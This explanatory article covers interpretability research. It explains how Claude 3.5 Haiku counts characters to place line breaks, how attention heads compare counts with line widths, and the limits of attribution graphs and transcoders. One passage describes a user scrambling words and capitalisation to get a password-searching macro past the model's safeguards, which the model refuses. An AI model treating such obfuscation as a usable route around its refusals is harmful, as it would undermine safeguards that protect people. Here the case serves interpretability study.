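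The school method also works for numbers of any length, because it repeats the same step for each column. The circuit for 36 + 59 computes only the last digit exactly, so it needs an estimate of the sum that is off by less than 5. For a sum of around ten billion, the estimate would have to be accurate to about one part in two billion. To add such numbers, the model would need exact paths for the other digits too, or would have to write the answer in several steps.

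## Counting characters to decide where a line ends

When Claude 3.5 Haiku continues text with a fixed line width, such as an old email or a court ruling, it has to work with quantities that the text never states, unlike the two numbers in the addition problem. No line in such text exceeds a set number of characters, so the model has to predict the line breaks as well as the words. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) traces how it does this.

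### Why the task is hard without letters

A person can see when a line is nearly full, but a language model receives each token as a number that does not indicate how many letters the token has. The model has to learn token lengths in training. To decide where a line ends, it then has to add up the lengths of the tokens since the last line break, infer the line width from earlier lines, and compare the space left with the length of the next word.

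A line that can hold 50 characters and already has 44 has room for 6 more. A six-letter word needs 7, including the space before it, so the line must break. Gurnee and colleagues used a similar prompt with a limit of 50, where the last line, "element with atomic number 13, also called", has 42 characters. In a second version, the atomic number is 50 and the next word is "tin".

| Characters used | Space left | Next word, with its space | Total | Result |
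|---|---|---|---|---|
| 44 | 6 | Six-letter word: 7 | 51 | Break |
| 44 | 6 | Five-letter word: 6 | 50 | Fits |
| 42 | 8 | "aluminum": 9 | 51 | Break |
| 42 | 8 | "tin": 4 | 46 | Fits |

The earlier lines only narrow the limit to between 49 and 52 characters. The first line has 49, and the next word, "the", would have brought it to 53. "Aluminum" might have fitted within the limit, but a model that goes by the length of earlier lines will break before it.

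For a broader test, the researchers removed the line breaks from a collection of prose and inserted new ones at line widths from 15 to 150 characters. At every width, the model predicted the breaks with high probability by the third line. Memorising a passage would not have been enough, because the same passage breaks in different places at different widths.

### How the model counts the characters used

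Each token's vector contains information about the token's length when it enters the first layer. Attention heads in the first two layers use this to keep a running count of the characters in the line. According to Gurnee and colleagues, these heads affect the count four times as much as the MLP layers do.

Each head roughly estimates the character count from where it attends. One head in the first layer attends to the previous line break for about the first four tokens of a line, then spreads its attention over more recent tokens. While it attends to the line break, the line can have only a few tokens so far, so the head's output favours counts of 5 to 20 characters. Once it stops attending to the line break entirely, the line must have about eight tokens, and its output favours a count of about 40. The head then lowers this estimate if the recent tokens are short and raises it if they are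 long.

Other heads switch at different distances from the line break, and the model adds their outputs. Five heads in the first layer account for 93 per cent of the variation in the true count, and 11 heads in the first two layers account for 97 per cent.

### A count as a position on a curve

The researchers searched a crosscoder's dictionary of 10 million features for ones that respond to the character count. A crosscoder is an auxiliary network related to the cross-layer transcoder. They found ten such features, each active over a range of counts. At the word "called", the 42nd character of its line, two were active, one for counts of about 35 to 55 and the other for about 45 to 65. The ranges overlap, and they widen as the count rises.

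Each character count corresponds to a position on a winding path, and each of these features is most active near a particular point on that path. Between two neighboring points, both features are partly active, and their relative strength shows where the count falls between them. The path is continuous, and nothing special happens at the points where a feature is most active.

To find the path, Gurnee and colleagues averaged the model's internal state for each character count from 1 to 150. The 150 averages form a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95 per cent of the variation among them. Mathematicians call such a curve a one-dimensional manifold because a single number specifies any position on it. The ten features alone reproduce the curve closely, with slight kinks near the landmarks.

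A curve that bends through a few dimensions can represent the count so that neighbouring values stay distinguishable without very long vectors, although some distant counts get slightly similar representations where the curve bends back towards itself. A straight line would be simpler, but it would have to be very long for the model to tell 41 from 42 and still have room for 150. The model also rescales its vectors before each layer, which would squeeze the larger counts on the line together. Giving every count its own dimension would avoid this but use 150 dimensions.

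The count is approximate. Probes trained to read it after the second layer were typically off by about five characters, which could easily change the result in the first two rows of the table. Later layers represent the count more precisely.

### How attention heads find the space left

The model represents the width of a finished line at the line-break token that ends it. It seems to count the characters in that line much as it counts those in the current line, though partly with different heads. Gurnee and colleagues did not find out how the model combines the widths of several earlier lines. It might use the largest width or an average that gives more weight to recent lines.

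The model finds the space left on the line by comparing this width with the character count at the current token. How much an attention head attends to an earlier token depends on the inner product of a vector computed from the current token and one computed from the earlier token. In heads that the researchers call boundary heads, the weights rotate the curve for the count so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. These heads therefore attend strongly to the previous line break when the current line is almost full.

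A simplified version with a single circle shows why this works for any width. If the head represents the count i and the width w as angles, its score can be

cos(a(w − i − d)),

where a converts characters into an angle and d is the head's preferred distance from the end of the line. Within one turn of the circle, the score is highest when the space left, w − i, equals d. If the model represented both quantities on a straight line, the inner product would depend on i × w, which keeps rising as the line fills and has no peak near the end.

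The weights of the real heads support this account. Before the rotation, the directions for counts and widths have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25, where 1 means two directions are identical. Inside a boundary head, the similarity rises to nearly 1, with the expected offset. A randomly chosen head in the same layer shows almost no such pattern.

One boundary head would not be enough. The first head's output is about the same with 5 characters left as with 17. Other heads have different offsets and respond most to changes in other ranges, so the sum of all the heads' outputs distinguishes all the distances that matter.

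An ordinary attribution graph treats attention patterns as fixed, so it would not explain this comparison. The researchers therefore analysed separately which features made a head attend to the line break. The strongest pair was a feature for a previous line of 40 to 60 characters and one for a current count of 35 to 50.

### Whether the next word fits

The boundary heads activate features for the space left on the line, regardless of the next word. Later layers combine these with features for the likely next word. In the graph for the "aluminum" prompt, the most influential feature is active only when the next word would exceed the limit. Its two largest inputs are a "say aluminum" feature and a feature for the approaching end of the line. When active, this most influential feature makes a line break more likely and "aluminum" less likely. Other features do the reverse when a word just fits.

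Near its end, the model represents the space left on the line and the length of the next word in almost perpendicular directions. Adding the two vectors therefore preserves both quantities, and a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that do not. Gurnee and colleagues found that, on real text, such a boundary would correctly rank a place where the line should break against one where it should not 91 per cent of the time. Some of the errors arise because the model predicts the wrong next word.

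This account is incomplete for words made of several tokens. The researchers think the model must have an additional mechanism for these words, but they did not find it.

### Interventions and misleading characters

Gurnee and colleagues deleted the dimensions that represent the count from one early layer. The model's predictions became much worse where the next token was a line break and barely changed elsewhere. In the "aluminum" prompt, they then replaced the representation of 42 characters with the average for other counts. Changing only the six dimensions of the curve changed whether the model broke the line. This resembles replacing Texas with California, except that the researchers could move the value along a scale. Similar changes to the representation of the space left on the line also controlled the line break.

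The researchers also used the mechanism to predict which inputs would disrupt the count. Some of the counting heads attend to the characters "@@" in git diffs (listings of code changes), because a new count may need to start there. When they inserted "@@" into the "aluminum" prompt without changing the line's length, the heads attended to it as well as to the previous line break, and the model no longer predicted the next one correctly.

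They tried 180 pairs of characters to test whether any odd insertion would do this. Most pairs moderately reduced the probability of a line break from its original 0.79 but left it the most likely token. A few, mainly pairs used in code, reduced it a great deal, and the counting heads also tended to attend to these pairs.

The researchers also asked the model directly which of two lines was shorter. Inserting "@@" could change its answer, and the effect depended on how much text came after the symbols, as we would expect if the model started counting again from "@@". This makes it less likely that code symbols affect line breaks simply by making the model expect a different kind of text.

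### Counting in open models

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) tested several families of open models on 1,000 web documents wrapped at 150 characters. GPT-2 models predicted only 12 to 20 per cent of the line breaks, compared with 71 to 78 per cent for Gemma 2 models. Size alone does not explain the difference, since a Pythia model with 410 million parameters reached 64 per cent and the much larger GPT-2 XL only 20. The researchers suspect that the results depend on how much formatted text the models saw in training. The score covers only places where a break was due, so it does not count breaks that models predicted too early.

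T-Tech also found curved representations of the count, usually strongest a few layers later than in Claude 3.5 Haiku. This evidence came from probes, so it does not show that the models use the curves. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (Todd, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Llama 3.1 8B does. Deleting the three main dimensions of the curve sharply increased the model's line-breaking errors, while deleting three random dimensions had little effect.

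Todd and colleagues then trained the model to make its curve more like an ideal helix, without telling it where lines should break. Its average error fell from 13.5 to 7.3 characters, compared with 4.6 after ordinary training on the task. But when they copied only the improved curve into the original model, the error fell only to 12.9. The training must therefore have changed something else that matters, and the curve is only part of the mechanism.

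*A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen, 2026) suggests that models use the comparison for more than line breaks. When Llama 3.1 70B was asked to write sentences with a given number of words, three attention heads each responded most strongly at a different stage of the sentence, and their combined output rose smoothly as the end approached. These heads align the current position with the target length much as the boundary heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku do.

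The target can also come from the context. The researchers gave the model two random strings of equal length, which led it to predict a third of the same length. They then replaced its internal state at the end of both strings with the state from a prompt with shorter strings. The model then predicted that the third string would end at about the shorter length. Probes built from the heads' outputs also responded near the ends of tweets, DNA sequences and table cells, though Dunefsky and colleagues did not intervene in most of these cases.

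### Looking one word ahead

In the "aluminum" prompt, the model represents a word it will write after the line break, and this representation helps cause the break. This is similar to choosing "an" because "accountant" comes next. By the standard in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, the line break involves an element of backward planning, because a later word affects an earlier token.

Checking whether the next word fits on the line is still a weaker form of looking ahead than choosing a rhyme. The model would write "aluminum" immediately if there were room, so it does not have to choose the word for a distant position. Only the word's length matters, and only for deciding whether a line break comes first. In the couplet, "rabbit" was active before the line began and changed the words that led up to it.

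The model does not seem to consider every possible next word. Ideally, it would add up the probabilities of all the words too long to fit on the line and assign the total to the line break. Gurnee and colleagues compared its predictions at the end of a line with those for the same text without line breaks, and the differences did not match what this method would produce.

After a line break, the model can use the position of the break to infer the length of the next word. If the line ended ten characters early, the next word was probably too long to fit. The researchers found features that represent the amount of unused space, which could help the model predict a longer word.

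### One curve or many features

The ten count features make a simple operation look complicated, though they aren't wrong. The comparison is a rotation when described through curves, but describing it through features requires connections between many ranges of counts and many ranges of widths. Gurnee and colleagues call the extra effort of working with so many pieces a "complexity tax".

Researchers also can't learn much about how the model represents the character count from a single feature, such as the one for counts of 35 to 55. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that sparse autoencoders often split curves into fragments in this way, so researchers have to examine groups of features together. In the line-breaking study, the researchers first found dozens of features that seemed vaguely related to line breaks. They saw how the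 features differed only when they plotted each one's activity against the exact number of characters.

The team still needed the features to find the mechanism. They had begun with probes alone and made little progress, partly because they had not thought to look for the line width and the current count as separate quantities. Once they knew what to look for, they could label every token with its exact count and draw the curve. This would be much harder for a concept without an obvious numerical scale, such as a possible diagnosis.

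## How reliable attribution graphs are

The graphs described so far are all ones that researchers could interpret. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples come from these successes. They call the examples existence proofs and say the limits of their tools bias the sample.

The researchers could not get a satisfactory explanation from the other three quarters of the graphs, but those graphs were not necessarily wrong. A graph is easier to understand when the model takes a few clear steps, so the published cases probably overrepresent prompts where it does. They show that Claude 3.5 Haiku can reach Austin through Texas, but not how often it works this way. This selection matters less when judging whether a published mechanism is real. Lindsey and colleagues tried to run their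 interventions only after choosing a case, so the results should not have influenced the choice.

### How closely the transcoders imitate the models

Even a clear graph may mislead, because it describes the replacement model rather than the original language model. Ameisen and colleagues measured how well their largest transcoders reproduce the MLP outputs of two models. The reconstruction error is roughly the share of the variation in those outputs that a transcoder fails to reproduce.

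| Model | Features in the transcoder | Features active per token | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18-layer research model | 10 million | 88 | 11.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30 million | 235 | 21.7% |

Open transcoders have similar errors. Draye and colleagues report that theirs capture about 70 to 80 per cent of the variation in GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B.

The replacement model for the 18-layer research model matched the original's next token 50 per cent of the time. Ameisen and colleagues tested it only on tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80 per cent confidence, so the figure for ordinary text is probably higher. The test is also strict, because an error in any layer can make the final prediction wrong. The 50 per cent figure does not apply to Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose transcoder has almost twice the reconstruction error.

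The local replacement model always gives the original output, so a graph's quality depends on how much of that output it traces to features rather than to error nodes. Ameisen and colleagues measure this with two scores. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that traces back through features to the words of the prompt. The completeness score gives partial credit by measuring how much of the input to the important nodes comes from sources other than error nodes.

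The research model completes the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via" with "telephone". The attribution graph for this prompt had a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61, which means that about two fifths of the influence started in error nodes. With per-layer transcoders, the completeness score was 0.78 and the replacement score was 0.37.

Pruning removes more of the explanation. At the default setting, it cut the acronym graph from 236 nodes to 55 and lowered completeness from 0.87 to 0.70. The simplified diagrams in the case studies leave out even more. They deliberately omit features that are necessary but unsurprising, such as those that mark a prompt as arithmetic, and Ameisen and colleagues chose not to measure how much of the output the diagrams explain.

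### How well the graphs predict experiments

A graph that describes the original model correctly should predict what happens when researchers remove a feature. Ameisen and colleagues tested this on 20 prompts. They removed each feature in turn from the original model, recorded the change in later features, and compared it with the influence shown in the graph. The Spearman correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean that the graph had all the effects in the right order and about 0 would mean that the two orders were unrelated.

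The graphs are therefore a fairly good guide to which effects are large, although the agreement on direct effects is partly automatic.

A harder test is to make the same change in the local replacement model and the original model, and compare how it spreads. In the 18-layer model, the results were similar one layer later, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction), but the normalised squared error was already about 0.4. The discrepancies grew from layer to layer. The direction of the change gradually became less accurate, but its size could become badly wrong, especially with larger transcoders.

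Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalisation denominators cause the errors in size. In the original model, a change that makes a vector longer also increases the number the model divides it by, which limits the change's effect, but the local replacement model keeps that number fixed. Per-layer transcoders predicted the direction about equally well, so the problem is not specific to cross-layer features.

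A short path in a graph is therefore more trustworthy than one that runs through many layers.

### Choices that affect the interventions

Researchers often have to suppress features far below zero before the output changes. Ameisen and colleagues think this is because their interventions capture only part of a mechanism. Some information about Texas, for example, may lie in error nodes or in features outside the "Texas" group, and would remain if that group were only set to zero. A negative value can cancel what remains, but such a strong intervention can also cause errors just by damaging the model, so a specific answer such as "Sacramento" is better evidence than a wrong answer alone.

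Reporting only the range of layers with the largest effect tends to exaggerate the typical effect. Running the same search with random features would show how much of the reported effect comes from choosing the best range. Few of the published cases include such a control, though Birardi and Paulo found that random features from the same layers almost never redirected Gemma 2 2B to the intended capital.

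Grouping features by hand makes the tests coarser. In the graph for Michael Jordan's sport, the supernode for his name includes a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to "Michael Jordan". Including it is defensible because it is active on the name and plays a suitable role in this prompt. But an experiment on the whole group can succeed even if some of its features don't do what the label suggests. Choosing the groups before the experiment, as Lindsey and colleagues did, does not prevent this.

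An attribution graph makes a separate prediction for every pair of connected features. The published interventions mostly check whether changing a whole group of features shifts other groups and the output in the expected direction. A graph can pass this test and still be wrong in many details.

### What the graphs leave out

Some omissions come from the design of the method, so a larger transcoder would not necessarily remove them. The most important is how attention patterns form, because the method treats them as fixed. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku what year the Second World War ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. In the graph for its correct answer, features for "B" in the list of options lead to the output "B". The graph shows where the letter came from, but not how the model picked it over A and C, because that choice depends on the attention patterns.

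Error nodes can also hide the crucial part of a computation. In one example, a user asks Claude 3.5 Haiku for an office macro that searches for passwords, scrambling some words and their capitalisation to get past the model's safeguards. The model refuses, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words are error nodes, so researchers cannot trace the refusal back to the words that caused it. The transcoder probably does badly here because the text is so unlike its training data. This makes the dispute about retrieval harder to settle, because unusual inputs are often the best way to distinguish a procedure from a memorised answer.

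Graphs also show only active features, but a model may give an answer because some feature is inactive. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that represent being unable to answer, which seem to be active by default when it responds to a user. A familiar name such as Michael Jordan activates other features that suppress them. The graph for a question about Jordan would normally omit the suppressed features, even though the model might have declined to answer if they had stayed active. The researchers found the suppressed features by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about an invented person, Michael Batkin.

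Finally, features can be too specific. For example, a transcoder may learn separate features for New York and Los Angeles, along with a general feature for US cities that doesn't respond to those two. This makes it hard to tell whether a model uses the same mechanism on two prompts, because different features may play the same role. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat the generality they find as a lower bound. A smaller transcoder learns broader features but captures less of the model's computation.

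The company Goodfire tested the method on a mechanism that researchers had already studied in detail and found overly specific features. In Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*, GPT-2 has to complete phrases such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a larger number. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report that the transcoder produced understandable features that help with the task, but many were active only for a narrow range of starting years. One feature promoted even numbers after an odd year, which does not help in choosing a larger number. The overall account of the mechanism differed somewhat from the one in the earlier work.

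### Tracing attention

Four months after the original papers, Anthropic published a partial remedy for the attention problem. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, explain an attention head's choice of position through pairs of features. Before the head compares positions, it gives each one a score:

score = x_qᵀ W x_k.

Here x_q is the vector at the current position, x_k is the vector at the earlier position, and W is a matrix that depends only on the head's weights. Both vectors are approximately sums of features, so the researchers can multiply the expression out:

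score = Σ_i Σ_j a_i b_j (u_iᵀ W v_j) + terms for biases and errors.

Feature i has activation a_i and direction u_i at the current position, and feature j has activation b_j and direction v_j at the earlier one. Each term measures how much one pair of features raises or lowers the score. The researchers also calculate how much each head contributes to each edge of the graph to identify which heads to examine.

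Attention to "correct answer" features explained much of how the model chose option B, "1945", in the multiple-choice question. These features are active around "1945", and the heads that carry "B" to the output tend to attend to them, more strongly when the context calls for a multiple-choice answer. When the researchers suppressed the features on option B and added them to another option, the model's answer changed. How the model recognises 1945 as correct remains unclear, because error nodes hide the relevant inputs from the question.

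Kamath and colleagues also used the method to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku answers whether a banana is yellow. They found that some attention heads respond when "banana" and the stated colour match, and others respond when they do not. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the input to these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". They found no clear evidence of the step one might expect, in which the model first recalls the colour of bananas and then compares it with the colour in the question.

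The same heads help to check whether 18 + 5 = 23. The model uses features for numbers five apart, which match the 5 in the question, and does not seem to compute 23 first. A correct answer therefore does not prove that the model computed the obvious intermediate result, so researchers have to test for hidden steps case by case.

Two transcoder features can be many layers apart, and the number of possible routes between them through the attention heads grows exponentially with that distance. To avoid this, Kamath and colleagues' new method uses sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one layer. But the connections through MLP layers are then no longer linear, and an explanation may be harder to interpret or may hold only for one prompt.

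The scores also do not fully explain the final attention pattern, because how much a head attends to one position depends on the scores of all the others. A head may attend to one word mainly because something lowered the score of another, and researchers still have to look for such effects by hand. In the experiment on a repeated name, they had to alter between 3 and 10 per cent of all heads, probably because other heads compensate when some stop attending.

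The work therefore fixes much of the attention problem on the prompts the researchers applied it to, but does little about error nodes or inactive features. Kamath and colleagues did not revisit the Dallas, rabbit or addition graphs. A later post in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread applies the same calculation to an attention head involved in rhyming, which attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". Features for the sound at the end of the line help direct its attention.

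Outside Anthropic, Neuronpedia offers a tool that lists the feature pairs behind attention in Qwen3-1.7B. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) write in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* that researchers still lack tools to understand why a model attends to a particular token. They propose another way to break attention scores into interpretable parts.

### A network with a known answer

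Nobody knows the true mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, so researchers cannot simply compare a graph with the right answer. They can do so for a network that they have built themselves. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, uses a small network that computes

(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d).

XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The researchers represent true as 1 and false as −1 in the inputs, and they set the network's weights by hand. Its first layer has four neurons:

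e = ReLU(a − b − 1)

f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1)

h = ReLU(d − c − 1).

If a and b differ, either e or f is 1, and otherwise both are 0. The neurons g and h do the same for c and d. The second layer has a single neuron,

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1),

which is 1 only if both pairs differ. For example, if a and c are true and b and d are false, then e and g are 1, so i = 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. If d is true instead, g falls to 0 and so does i.

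So the network computes the answer in two steps. Cutting the connection between its layers destroys the result, which confirms that the second step depends on the first.

The researchers then trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs. It reproduced both layers' outputs perfectly, but with enough pressure towards sparsity, its second-layer features were never active. Its first-layer features produced the final answer directly, in effect replacing a two-step calculation with a lookup table. Four of these features each responded to one of the four inputs that make the expression true, and another four responded to cases in which one of the XORs is false.

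A graph built from this transcoder would show the inputs leading straight to the answer, with the intermediate values as a side branch. Per-layer transcoders avoided this error because a feature in the first layer could not write to the second layer's output. The second transcoder therefore had to read the intermediate values, as the real neuron does.

### Why the sparsity penalty rewards the shortcut

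Training rewards a transcoder for accurate outputs and few active features. When the whole expression is true, the lookup table needs only one active feature, which sets both the intermediate values and the answer. A faithful version would need at least one more feature in the second layer.

The penalty also depends on the length of a feature's decoder vectors joined end to end, so the extra output is not free, but it is cheap. If a feature writes a vector of length r to each of N layers, the joined vector has length

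√(r² + r² + … + r²) = √N × r.

For two layers this is about 1.41r, while the lengths of two separate features' vectors, each of length r, would total 2r. The tanh function in the penalty reduces the added penalty further. A transcoder can therefore have a lower penalty if an early feature produces the output that a later one otherwise would, as long as the outputs remain accurate. Anthropic's transcoders use a penalty of this form.

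A related error can occur within a single layer. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, trained a transcoder to imitate a network that computes the absolute value of each number in a list. The network needs two neurons for each number x:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

With varied training data, the transcoder learned the same solution. Olah then made one list, with 1 in the first three places and 0 elsewhere, about 5 per cent of the training data. The transcoder developed a feature for that list, although the network processes the list like any other. The feature handles three numbers at once, so it makes the activity sparser.

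A transcoder can thus make a model appear to have memorised something when it has not. In the toy example, Olah removed the false feature and mostly fixed the problem by changing the training objective to penalise differences between the transcoder's Jacobian and the network's. A Jacobian records how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. In the network, each output depends only on its own input, but the false feature makes three outputs depend on all three inputs. Olah presents the experiment as preliminary and does not expect a perfect match between the Jacobians to be desirable in real models, where superposition blurs the Jacobian.

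### Evidence from GPT-2 and Gemma

The XOR network is tiny, and a transcoder can easily learn a lookup table for its 16 possible inputs. A language model has so many possible inputs that a transcoder might have to learn the real steps instead. The researchers therefore looked for signs of the same error in two language models.

In the smallest GPT-2 model, with a cross-layer transcoder, the average number of active features was often more than three times as high in the first layer as in later layers. With per-layer transcoders trained in the same way, the numbers were similar across layers. In Gemma 2 2B, nearly all of the features' contribution to the most likely output came from the first two layers with a cross-layer transcoder, but it was spread fairly evenly across layers with per-layer ones.

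Both results fit the theory, but they do not show that the transcoders erase real steps. Cross-layer features exist partly to merge repeated copies of the same concept, and this harmless merging would also shift activity towards the early layers.

A more telling example is a standard software licence that Gemma has memorised. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", the model predicts "sell". The per-layer graph has one group of features for forms of the word "sell" and another for lists of present-tense verbs, which together produce the right word and form. In the cross-layer graph, the researchers found no counterpart to the verb-list features, and most connections ran directly from the first two layers. Someone who saw only this graph would conclude that the model had simply memorised the phrase.

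The verb-list features seem to affect Gemma's own predictions. Suppressing them changed the prediction from "sell" to "selling" and had a similar effect on a licence the researchers invented. They were also active in 11 of 20 other prompts with lists of present-tense verbs and in none of 20 control prompts. The researchers concede that the per-layer transcoder could have introduced structure that the model lacks, but the steering results make this less likely.

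Ameisen and colleagues had noticed a similar discrepancy in the 18-layer model. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders showed Copenhagen features activating Denmark features, and the two groups then reinforcing each other over several layers. The cross-layer graph did not show this interaction. If it also happens in the original model, the cross-layer graph is unfaithful.

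In an online discussion of the XOR result, one reader pointed out that a single layer could compute the same function and asked whether the number of steps mattered. Georg Lange, a co-author of the paper, replied that it does, because the real network uses two steps and a transcoder is supposed to show how the network works. Another reader cared about unfaithfulness only where it leads to wrong predictions about unfamiliar inputs, and suggested testing the toy transcoder on inputs other than true and false. Lange liked the test but thought faithfulness requires more than correct predictions. He gave the example of two models that multiply any numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school, which no test of their answers could tell apart.

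The disagreement is partly about what a graph is for. A shortcut that always gives the right output may be good enough for predicting what a model will do, but not for deciding whether the model retrieves an answer or works through steps.

The researchers' preferred remedy is to penalise the decoder vectors for each layer separately, so that the penalty for writing to N layers grows in proportion to N instead of √N, but they had not tested this. A third reader had tried something similar on Qwen 3 and saw little change in how active features were spread across the layers. Letting each feature write only to the next few layers might help more and would also reduce the compute needed for training.

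### Erased steps and invented steps

The error in the XOR test hides steps, so it cannot explain why a "Texas" step appears in the Dallas graph. If anything, the step appeared even though the training objective favours going directly from "Dallas" to "Austin". The graph's direct connection from an early "Dallas" feature to a late "say Austin" feature is more doubtful, because a cross-layer transcoder might create such a shortcut by merging part of a longer route into a single edge.

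For the same reason, a step's absence from a cross-layer graph is weak evidence that the model doesn't use that step. This applies to the poems in which Lindsey and colleagues found no planned word. They similarly warn that if a safety audit using their method found nothing wrong with a model, this would be only modest evidence that the model was safe, because the method could easily have missed a problem.

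Graphs may also contain steps that the model does not take. Lindsey and colleagues warn that an indirect effect in a graph, such as one feature acting on another through an intermediate one, "may not even exist within the underlying model". The XOR test demonstrates a different kind of error, so it does not rule this one out. We therefore can't accept the Texas step just because the known bias is toward omitting steps.

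The swap experiment is still the best evidence for the hidden step, because its result depends on the real layers after the intervention, not on the replacement model's approximation of them. But it doesn't confirm every edge in the graph.

### Checks that need no transcoder

Researchers can test some of the same claims without learned features by using activation patching. They copy part of a model's internal state from one run into another, as in the experiments that changed the rhyme in Gemma 3 27B. The copied state comes from a real run, so it is usually closer to normal activity than a feature set to minus ten times its usual value. It also includes any information a transcoder would miss. But the copied state may carry many kinds of information, so a successful patch locates relevant information without identifying it.

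A probe tests for one concept that researchers chose in advance, and it may detect information that the model never uses. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues see probes and patching as complements to attribution graphs. A graph can suggest a mechanism that nobody had thought of, which probes and patching can then test.

Circuit tracing does not require transcoders. Arora and colleagues trace a version of the Dallas circuit using the model's own neurons, so there is no reconstruction error. They calculate each neuron's contribution to the output with a linear approximation of the model, then test the resulting circuit in the real model.

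For one test, they used sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", where the next verb has to agree with "athlete". They kept a chosen set of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, replaced the others with their average activity, and calculated

faithfulness = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)].

m is the difference between the scores of the right and wrong verb forms. M is the full model, C is the model with only the chosen neurons intact, and ∅ is the model with all neurons averaged. A faithfulness of 1 means the chosen neurons fully preserve the model's preference for the right form. About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness, roughly matching circuits made from sparse-autoencoder features.

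Arora and colleagues challenge the idea that neurons are too tangled to serve as the parts of a circuit. Ameisen and colleagues had found neurons clearly inferior to transcoder features, but they had first set weakly active neurons to zero. Arora and colleagues argue that this made the comparison unfair, since the same tracing method can use all the neurons unchanged.

On the Dallas question, the method selected 257 neurons in the instruction-tuned version of the model. The researchers picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups that match the supernodes in the Claude 3.5 Haiku graph. Altering any group except "state" changed the model's most likely answer. When they suppressed the "Texas" neurons, the model named the capital of a different state.

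They also tested one "say a capital" neuron on 50 similar questions. Varying its activity between zero and twice the normal level changed the top answer from the capital to the state in most cases. This intervention is much milder than those on Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the result shows that the neuron plays the same part in many questions.

The neuron method shares some weaknesses of attribution graphs. It also freezes attention patterns when it calculates contributions. The researchers still chose the 23 neurons and their groups by hand, and some labels are imprecise. One "Dallas" neuron responds mainly to Houston, and one "say Austin" neuron responds to words ending in "un".

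A more radical alternative is to train models that are easier to trace. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* describes models trained with most of their weights forced to zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections. The resulting circuits are much simpler, but making the weights sparser reduces the model's capability. The method also requires training a new model, so it cannot directly show how an existing production model works.

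## Whether results from production models answer the small-model objection

The small-model objection is based on the early networks' small size, synthetic data, narrow task and near-perfect training. Claude 3.5 Haiku has none of these properties. But researchers traced it on short, simple prompts, so parts of the objection still apply, though less strongly.

### The four premises

The objection's premise about size doesn't hold for Claude 3.5 Haiku, which is far larger than a transformer with one layer or eight. Researchers also found a similar hidden Texas step in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, so the evidence doesn't depend on one model.

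The premise about synthetic data also fails, because nobody prepared the model's training text for these experiments. The contrast between synthetic data and human text is less sharp for newer models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 lists public web pages, data from other companies, contractors and consenting users, and data Anthropic generated itself. Anthropic then trained the model further with reinforcement learning. But the data mixture is still very different from the single-task data of the small networks.

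The small-model objection assumes a narrow task, which is false of Claude 3.5 Haiku but partly true of the experiments. The model learned addition alongside everything else in its training text, so a procedure can form in a network that is not devoted to it. But the researchers traced prompts such as a sentence about a capital, a sum of two short numbers, a couplet and a textbook diagnosis. Researchers sometimes choose familiar tasks on purpose. Hanna and Ameisen's *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* uses tasks that models had probably seen in training, because models tend to do better on them. Familiar tasks are a good place to look for a procedure, but they are also where recalling a memorized answer would work best. The best evidence that a traced part has wider uses is the feature for adding 6 and 9, which the model also uses in journal citations and astronomical tables.

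The premise about near-perfect training fails as stated, and evidence from open models also counts against a narrower version, that procedures form only for skills a model has nearly mastered. Claude 3.5 Haiku fits the narrower version, since it gets every two-digit sum right and gives "Austin" a probability of 98 per cent. But in the open models, parts of the procedure exist before the skill is reliable. Gemma 2 2B has the Texas step although it gives "Austin" a probability of only about 30 per cent, and the Qwen-3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters have features for "accountant" although they often fail to write "an" before it.

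### Features shared across languages

Lindsey and colleagues compared how models represent the same content in different languages and found some evidence that larger models rely less on separate stored patterns. A sceptic might expect the opposite, because a larger network can memorise more.

The researchers first asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The three attribution graphs were very similar. Features for small size and for antonyms led to features for largeness, and most of these did not depend on the language. Separate features for the language of the prompt then helped to select the right word. Of the 27 features in the shared groups, 20 were active on all three prompts, though only ten were influential enough to appear in all three pruned graphs.

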